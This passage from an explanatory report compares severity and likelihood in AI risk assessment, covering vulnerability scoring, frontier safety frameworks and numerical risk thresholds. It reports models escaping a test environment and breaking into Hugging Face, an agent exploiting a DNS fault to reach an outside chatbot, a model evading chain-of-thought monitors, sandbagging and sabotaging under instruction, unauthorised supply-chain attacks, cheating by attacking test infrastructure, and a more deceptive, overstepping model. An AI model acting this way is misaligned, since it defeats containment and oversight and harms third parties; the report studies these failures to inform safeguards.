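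A larger discrepancy in the same data is easier to trust. Without a defence, 35 of the 50 trials (70 percent) reached L3 or above, while the attack success rate was 48 percent. The benchmark probably counted only attacks that achieved their whole goal, which would exclude an agent that completed half of a harmful task.

The scale ranks actions by type rather than by how much damage they do, so sending an attacker a lunch menu and sending them medical records are both L4, while deleting the only copy of a user's thesis is L3. The tests were also limited to one simulated office and one kind of attack.

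Another approach is to look at a model's worst answers instead of its average. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, had three AI judges rate 11 models' answers to 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. The ratings ran from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. If hᵢ is the rating for one kind of harm, an answer's combined score is

L = −Σ log(1 − hᵢ)

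The main result for each model is the average of L over the worst 5 percent of prompts, called the conditional value at risk. An average over all prompts can hide rare, severe failures. A model that scores 0.5 on every prompt has the same overall average as one that scores 10 on 5 percent of prompts and 0 on the rest, but their averages over the worst 5 percent are 0.5 and 10.

In their main results, Abhishek and colleagues found no twofold gap in worst answers between models with similar averages, although they claim such models can differ by more than that. Ranking the 11 models by their worst 5 percent of answers gives the same order as ranking them by average, except that two neighbours, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, change places. Gemini averaged 0.46 and scored 3.50 on its worst 5 percent, while Claude averaged 0.45 and scored 3.78.

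The measure could still help set a limit on bad answers, but its scores are not calibrated to real harm. The worst 5 percent is also only about 45 of the 901 answers. Even if none of the 901 answers were catastrophic, the 3/n rule means that the true rate of catastrophic answers could still be about 1 in 300.

### Severity and likelihood in software security

Software security has separate scores for severity and likelihood, along with records of which flaws attackers later exploited. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". Users can adjust this score for current threats and their own systems, but the adjustments are optional. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

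Many organisations have used CVSS alone to decide what to fix first, for instance by repairing every flaw with a score of 7 or more. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from the company that maintains EPSS, compares this rule with a cut-off on likelihood:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of those fixes that addressed exploited flaws | Share of exploited flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
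| CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | About 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS cut-off | 6% | 47% | About the same |

Of the roughly 239,000 flaws compared, the severity rule would require repairing about 121,000 and the likelihood rule about 14,000. Roytman and Jacobs (2019) had already found, in *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*, that attackers exploited only 5 to 7 percent of the flaws selected by the same CVSS rule.

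CVSS was of some use as a guide to exploitation. Fixing the flaws rated 7 or more would have covered about three quarters of the exploited ones, compared with about half for fixing a random half of all flaws. The figures imply that attackers exploited about 6 percent of the flaws rated 7 or more and about 2 percent of the others, perhaps because severe flaws are more useful to them.

The comparison favours EPSS because it measures how well each rule predicts exploitation, which only EPSS is designed to do. It counts every exploited flaw equally, whether the attack disabled a hospital or defaced a blog. It therefore shows that severity alone is an inefficient guide to which flaws attackers will use, but it doesn't show how much damage either rule would prevent. An organisation that used only EPSS could leave a flaw unpatched because attackers were unlikely to exploit it, even if an attack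 would shut down a power station.

Security practice has nevertheless moved towards likelihood as AI models find more flaws than people can fix. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) advises companies to fix first the flaws that the US government lists as already exploited, then every flaw above a chosen EPSS cut-off. Neither criterion includes severity. Empirical Security agrees with the advice but calls it only the first step.

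NIST, the US standards agency, has made a similar change in its national database of security flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in April 2026 NIST stopped routinely adding its own severity score to flaws already scored by the organisation that registered them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), NIST aims to process flaws known to have been exploited within one business day and will leave others "Not Scheduled", without automatically adding severity scores. This resembles screening by probability first, so a severe flaw that nobody has yet exploited may wait for an assessment.

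A member of the EPSS special interest group warns on a CERT/CC site that the process behind EPSS's predictions is opaque, that the group has no formal oversight of the model's development, and that the donated data and work could stop at any time. EPSS's probabilities also depend on which attacks the training data includes. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a comparison of versions 3 and 4, attributes a shift in the scores partly to added malware data. After such an update, a company with a set cut-off score might have to fix more or fewer flaws even if the danger had not changed.

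The model's makers can at least check its predictions and correct its mistakes, because they record attacks on about 12,000 different flaws every month. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the version released in June 2026 scored 0.633 at ranking exploited flaws above the rest, up from 0.514 for the previous version. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. Chen and colleagues had no comparable record of which chatbot answers people had used to cause harm, so they could not check their estimates of likelihood in this way.

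## Capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they will happen, so developers of the most capable models base their main safety commitments on capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do or help someone do. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* sets out the general approach, in which a developer specifies thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if those safeguards are not in place. The document calls them "risk thresholds", but most thresholds in company frameworks concern capabilities.

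### From a severe outcome to a safeguard

A developer starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people. The developer then works out how an AI model could contribute and names a capability that would make the outcome much easier to bring about, such as guiding a novice through the production of a known pathogen. Finally, it chooses tests that should reveal this capability and decides which safeguards a model with it would need.

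Likelihood affects which outcomes a framework covers, since a developer leaves out those it considers far-fetched. If test results are ambiguous, the developer also has to judge how likely the model is to have the capability. Likelihood matters most in deciding whether safeguards are good enough, because that depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and how often they would succeed.

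The capability tests deliberately leave out how likely misuse is. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. It treats the result as a lower bound because better tools may appear later. The result would be the same whether the company planned to offer the model to a hundred vetted researchers or a billion users, although the expected harm could differ greatly.

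OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can then ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by experts. The group uses all the evidence, not just the test scores, to judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

### Severity and likelihood in OpenAI's framework

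OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no numerical threshold for likelihood. A harm is "plausible" if someone can identify a causal path to it, which is possible even for extremely improbable harms. The framework also requires that the harm be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with older tools, such as those of 2021, and that OpenAI be able to measure the capability.

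These criteria can exclude very severe harms. A nuclear weapon could kill far more than thousands of people, but in 2025 OpenAI put nuclear and radiological capabilities on a list for further research instead of among those it tracks most closely. It explained that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and classified knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the process outside a classified setting. The shortage of fissile material makes an attack less likely, but the secrecy only makes the danger harder to measure.

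OpenAI tracks three categories of capability, each with a High and a Critical threshold.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps novices create known threats | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help |
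| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a skilled mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

In biology, the High threshold is mainly about likelihood. OpenAI describes the associated risk as a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks of known kinds. The Critical threshold is mainly about severity, since a new agent that spread easily could kill millions. But a model that could make a known biological weapon without human help would also be Critical. More people could obtain the weapon, though it would be no deadlier than before.

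A Critical model therefore does not always add more expected harm than a High one. Suppose a High model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which adds 4.5 expected deaths a year. A Critical model that creates a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of an attack that kills 3 million people adds only 3.

The other categories are harder to sort by likelihood or severity. In cybersecurity, OpenAI expects a High model to increase the volume of existing attacks, while a Critical one could let a single attacker cause a catastrophe. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is that, for several months, a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. OpenAI is concerned that such rapid progress could produce new capabilities faster than people can oversee them, which could affect both the likelihood and the severity of many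 harms.

Once a model reaches a threshold, the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This step requires a judgement about likelihood in actual use. OpenAI lists the ways harm could happen, matches each to safeguards, and sets how effective each safeguard should be. But the framework does not specify how low the probability of severe harm has to be. Two members of the group could agree that it was 1 in 10,000 a year and still disagree about whether to release the model. The group sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

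OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It may do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. The reasoning is that refusing a request prevents less harm when the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. However, if several developers reasoned this way, each could add little to the risk while together they added a lot.

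### A lower threshold for severity

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and the EU, has a much lower severity threshold than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If "thousands" of deaths in the Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000, the threshold for deaths is at least 40 times lower. The threshold for damage is at least 200 times lower.

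The capability thresholds hardly changed. The Governance Framework sorts models into three tiers. Its definitions of Tier 2 and Tier 3 for biological threats repeat those of High and Critical almost word for word, as does its definition of Tier 3 for cybersecurity. A model could therefore be in the lowest tier even if it could help someone carry out a $2 billion cyberattack with known methods. Perhaps OpenAI believes the same capabilities lead to harms of both sizes. If so, the severity figure has little effect on when stronger safeguards begin.

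The lower figure may have more effect on which subjects the framework covers. OpenAI left persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework because its risks did not meet the criteria, including the definition of severe harm. The Governance Framework includes "harmful manipulation", such as interference in elections, though OpenAI is still working out how to assess it.

The newer framework also gives likelihood a more explicit role. OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, and that it considers both when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But it gives no maximum probability, and uses the capability tiers as estimates of risk "where appropriate and practicable".

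Lawmakers have similarly used numbers for severity and words for likelihood. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover the most capable models, and the RAISE Act originally had a higher casualty threshold.

| Text | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Plausible" |
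| OpenAI's Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
| RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 | Death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable risk" |

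The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

None of these words has a fixed probability. If one developer takes "material" to mean a yearly chance of at least 1 in 100 and another takes it to mean at least 1 in a million, their thresholds for an accident that kills 60 people differ by a factor of 10,000. Courts often apply such words to particular cases using evidence about what a reasonable company would have done, but they will have little to compare a case with if that kind of accident has never happened before.

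OpenAI's summary of the severity threshold is also narrower than the threshold in California's law, because it mentions only "fatalities" while the law also counts serious injuries. An incident that seriously injured 60 people without killing anyone would be large enough to meet the law's threshold but is not among the framework's stated examples.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also began with capability thresholds. It linked them to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold resembles OpenAI's High threshold for biology, and neither includes a probability that anyone will carry out an attack.

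In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on published risk reports, in which the company discusses a model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk together. These reports could give likelihood a larger role than a capability threshold does. But the new policy also leaves more to Anthropic's judgement, because the company is no longer committed to stopping if a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready.

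Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, several of them refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", the phrase that Anterola and colleagues quote for cyberattacks. One way to write this is

additional expected harm = Σ [P(E | model) − P(E | no model)] × s(E)

where the sum includes only events E whose severity s(E) is at least some level S. If a model doubled the yearly chance of an attack that kills 2,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, it would add two expected deaths. A thousand small frauds would add nothing, however much they cost in total. On this reading, DeepMind's threshold is a severity-first rule with expected harm at the second stage. It combines likelihood and severity more explicitly than OpenAI's does, but the definition contains no figure for either S or the amount of additional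 harm that matters. In practice, evaluators still test capabilities.

Google DeepMind has stated that any harm that happens regularly is not severe. Taken literally, this confuses frequency with severity. Fatal road crashes happen every day and kill more than a million people a year, but their frequency does not make each one less severe.

On the most charitable reading, "severe" refers to single events large enough to disrupt a whole society. No society could function for long if such events happened regularly, so harms that happen regularly must be smaller. This is a reasonable observation about the past, and it would explain why a company might learn from experience how to handle common harms but need to prevent severe ones in advance. As a definition, though, it would mean that a harm stopped being severe once AI made it common. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is meant to prevent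 known kinds of attack from becoming more frequent in this way.

### When a company cannot rule out a capability

Tests often fail to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold for ASL-3. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

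OpenAI has followed the same rule. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Coulton reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025) that the company was making the same assumption about its upcoming models. In the Governance Framework, OpenAI now says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

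This uncertainty concerns whether the model has a capability, not how often harm will happen. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30 percent chance that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If it can, the yearly chance of a severe attack with its help is 1 in 10,000. If it cannot, the chance is practically zero. The overall chance is 30 percent of 1 in 10,000, or 3 in 100,000. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the company acts as if the model were capable, which would make the chance 1 in 10,000. Readers cannot calculate either figure from a news report that the company "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability.

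Like the 3/n bound, the rule gives companies a reason to test more, because poor tests leave them with more safeguards to build. A company could still avoid those safeguards by accepting weak evidence that a model lacks the capability.

The worse it would be to leave out necessary safeguards, the less evidence of a dangerous capability a company should require before adding them. As with a filter's cut-off, the company has to choose how high the probability must be before it acts. The phrase "cannot rule out" leaves that choice unstated, because evaluators can almost never reduce the probability to zero.

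The precaution is also more disruptive at some thresholds than at others. A mistaken High rating might lead a company to block some legitimate questions about biology, while a mistaken Critical rating might delay the training of its next model by months. The company might reasonably want stronger evidence before accepting that delay, but the harm from failing to act could also be greater.

### What followed the Critical rating

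The first Critical rating came soon after a security failure. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the main model involved was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. If the escaped model was about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, harm did not require a Critical capability. Weak isolation and the lack of monitoring made harm more likely.

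On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which had not been involved in the breach. It tightened isolation and protection of the model's weights, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the Preparedness Framework required.

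The 2025 text of the framework is stricter. At the Critical level for cybersecurity, it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that some Astra training and testing already met the company's new requirements, while a significant number of tasks remained paused. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI later said the two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face breach, so that pause does not show what the Critical threshold achieved.

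Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on what it means to have "specified" safeguards. The company could argue that it did so on 7 August, when it listed new controls, and that it then had to stop only the work that lacked them. It had also not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. A critic could reply that the framework refers to a Critical standard, as it does to a High one, and that a list of measures is not a standard outsiders can use to check the company's work. The critic could add that a commitment to "halt" constrains a developer very little if the developer can satisfy it by writing new requirements on the same day.

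OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it promised to revise the framework, but on 1 September it still applied the 2025 definition of Critical to Astra. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this, and described full safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, as an aspiration.

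The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of its ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen that test's answers in training, OpenAI built another from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking the second test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. It also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

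A model at the Critical level can still fail difficult tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, tested models on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges at the most difficult level, "Elite".

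### Judging whether the safeguards were enough

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. It restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, much as Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April. A model rated Critical can therefore still be released, because the rating describes its capability without safeguards, while the release decision depends on the risk with safeguards in place.

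The announcement contains several figures about likelihood, but none is the probability of severe harm. In a test of requests for forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers and investigates suspicious accounts, which should lower the chance of misuse, but the announcement gives no estimate of the reduction.

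OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems without being asked. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later found that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The results are compatible because each rate applies to the situations in that test, but an estimate of likelihood can depend heavily on the choice of scenario, even when the model is the same.

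OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but this safeguard had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to break security rules overall. Harmful actions may therefore have become rarer, but each one more likely to go undetected. If a model misbehaves half as often but its monitor misses twice the share of cases, the number of undetected cases stays the same.

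Monitoring prevents harm only if someone responds in time. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's August policy was to pause such activity if staff could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The company then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October because containment had failed, not because of a new capability rating or a severe harm.

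OpenAI also decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. Capability thresholds don't measure these tendencies. They would treat an obedient model and a disobedient one alike if both had the same skills, so OpenAI needed a different kind of test to tell them apart.

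In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by employees, and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think training a model to behave well is enough yet. Its systems should cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

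The company combines several layers of protection so that one can work if another fails. If four layers each had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, all four would fail together 1 time in 10,000. But the layers may share a weakness. A model that can hack might disable isolation and monitoring in the same attack, and the chance of all four failing could then be much closer to 10 percent. The estimated likelihood therefore depends partly on the capability that the safeguards are meant to contain.

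OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, as Critical. Neither rating is an estimate of how often attacks will happen. If a model took over a simulated company network in every run of a test, with its safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, that would be strong evidence of capability. The chance that a member of the public could use the model to attack a real company would also depend on whether the safeguards hold, whether the company has defenders, and how many people try.

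## Numerical limits on the risk from frontier models

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given level of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the example of a company committing to keep the chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed the limits that other industries use and asked whether AI companies should adopt them.

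### Aviation and nuclear power

In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once per billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Industries with two such limits often require companies to keep reducing any risk that falls between them until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

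A limit also has to specify which accidents it covers. US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, such as falling debris. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total risk. A company that applied the combined limit to each danger separately could accept about three times as much risk.

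Limits for large accidents vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits.

Nobody could check the aviation limit just by watching planes fly, because the 3/n rule would require three billion flight-hours without a failure. Engineers instead divide an accident into steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes how they use event trees to trace what could follow an initial fault, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system fails. If a plane crashes only when three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the crash rate is one per billion hours. Engineers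 can measure each system's failure rate, and airlines can count the flight-hours.

OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post about discussions at the AI Action Summit, warns readers to "beware the analogy" with these industries. Some participants pointed out that frontier models are new and constantly changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that the models have too many uses for anyone to estimate the risks easily. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

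That reply is only partly convincing. Early nuclear plants had no long record of accidents, but they contained pumps and valves that engineers could test separately. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Attackers also change their methods when a safeguard stops them, so a failure rate measured last year may no longer apply.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

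The main argument for risk thresholds is that they limit harm to society directly, while capability thresholds limit a proxy for it. Koessler and colleagues add that a common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company treat different dangers consistently. Without one, it might unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from hacking as from biological weapons. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. Because the limit does not prescribe particular safeguards, companies can look for better ones.

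The main objection to numerical limits is that the risk estimates are unreliable, partly because nobody has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers. A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or require separate assessors to estimate each step of an attack. Another objection is that someone has to decide how much risk is worth accepting for the benefits of AI. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make this decision implicitly whenever they release a model.

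For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit the absolute increase in risk from AI, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the right baseline for comparison is often unclear, and counting competitors' models as part of the existing risk could let one company's recklessness excuse another's.

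They recommend defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Suppose a company lets its model add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a certain kind of attack succeeding, and 100 people attempt one each year. The model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by about one in a million. The capability threshold is the test result at which evaluators would expect an increase of that size. If 1,000 people made an attempt each year, the permitted increase would be ten times smaller, so the company would need a stricter capability threshold.

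Koessler and colleagues also say companies may compare risk estimates directly with the limit, but only as one consideration among several. A company whose estimate exceeds the limit might have to notify its board or run more tests. This is reasonable while estimates are poor, but it weakens one argument for having a limit, because a company that can overrule its own limit can still rationalize a release.

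### A worked estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to carry out this approach in July 2026 by translating companies' capability thresholds into expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year (N) by the probability of success (P) and the harm per success (h). They subtract the harm expected without AI, add up the results, and multiply by a factor s for how widely available the model is:

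added harm = s × Σ (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The factor s is 1 if the public can use the model through an API, an interface for software developers.

The baseline of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage is divided among ten kinds of attack. The figure for ransomware against large companies is $100 billion, which assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, and $4 million in damage from each success.

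They then estimate the effect of giving the public access to Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 out of 10 runs. They assume that this access would lead to 5,000 more ransomware attempts against large companies and that 60 percent of these would succeed. The added harm would then be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Success rate | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
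|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller companies | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
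| Four kinds of highly skilled attack | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | About $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

The table counts only the extra attempts, so it assumes that existing attackers gain nothing from the model. If their success rate also rose to 60 percent, ransomware against large companies would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Making the same change to the first six rows would raise the total to about $164 billion.

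The release conditions have an even larger effect. Anterola and colleagues estimate that publishing the model's weights would double the added harm to $135.8 billion, because users could copy the model and remove its safeguards. Safety filters on a public API would reduce the added harm to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers would reduce it to about $0.3 billion. To keep it below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access.

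The $1 billion limit comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk, which applies to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they compare it with a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. In their model, only critical infrastructure attacks and national-scale attacks average at least $1 billion in harm. Their figures imply that public access would add one such incident about every 380 years, or about $10 million a year in expected harm. Some other attacks might also exceed $1 billion, because losses vary around the average. But a rule that counted only catastrophic incidents could permit a release that a limit on total expected harm would forbid.

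Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for all these parameters. They adjusted the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion and cite no evidence for the effects of the release conditions. Even if every other assumption is right, the added harm from public access ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion across the baseline's 90 percent interval. The success rates are also uncertain. Multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack on a large company gives 8.4 percent, while the table lists 60 percent, and the paper does not resolve this discrepancy.

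The model's measured hacking ability has little effect on the total. About 73 percent of the added harm comes from the first four rows, so a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues think AI helps defenders most against the attacks in these rows, but their estimate doesn't include that help. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the harm in those rows, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

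Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold, not one based on these dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the simulated attack at least once in a fixed number of trials with a fixed computing budget. They use the harm estimate mainly to explain why the threshold matters and which kinds of release need scrutiny.

### Why biology has no number

The same method did not produce a number for biological attacks. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the baseline number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three quantities, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against.

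Anterola and colleagues could still describe how the stages of an attack fit together. If every stage must succeed, raising the success rate of planning from 50 to 100 percent only doubles the overall probability, which stays very small if the laboratory work is still difficult. Some stages can be completed by any of several routes, so an estimate based on a single route would be too low.

The best available tests do not establish a numerical limit on the risk. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 raised scores on written laboratory plans by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's threshold of 2. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the difference may be due to chance. Raising a plan's score also does not raise the probability of a successful attack by the same factor.

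For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues proposed a limit on the speed of progress instead of trying to estimate harm. The limit is five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculated that Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend.

### How far estimates can differ

Anterola and colleagues used a single value for each input. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, instead asked experts for ranges and carried that uncertainty through to the result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains their method, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts it among the few methods that provide a foundation for the field.

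Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage. They used scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate how AI changes these inputs. Nine security experts worked on one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For each benchmark level, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in between. They then discussed and revised their answers.

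The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, because collecting thousands of estimates from people would take too long. A simulation repeatedly drew values from the ranges and combined them into a distribution of yearly losses. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the estimated risk.

Claude's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so if three quantities are each 70 percent lower, their product is about 37 times smaller. In the ransomware scenario, the human and AI estimates of the added risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

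The human estimates were also heavily skewed. A few very high values pulled their average above at least three quarters of the simulated results. A company could therefore exceed a limit on expected harm even though most of the simulated results were below that limit. Using the median instead would largely ignore the worst outcomes.

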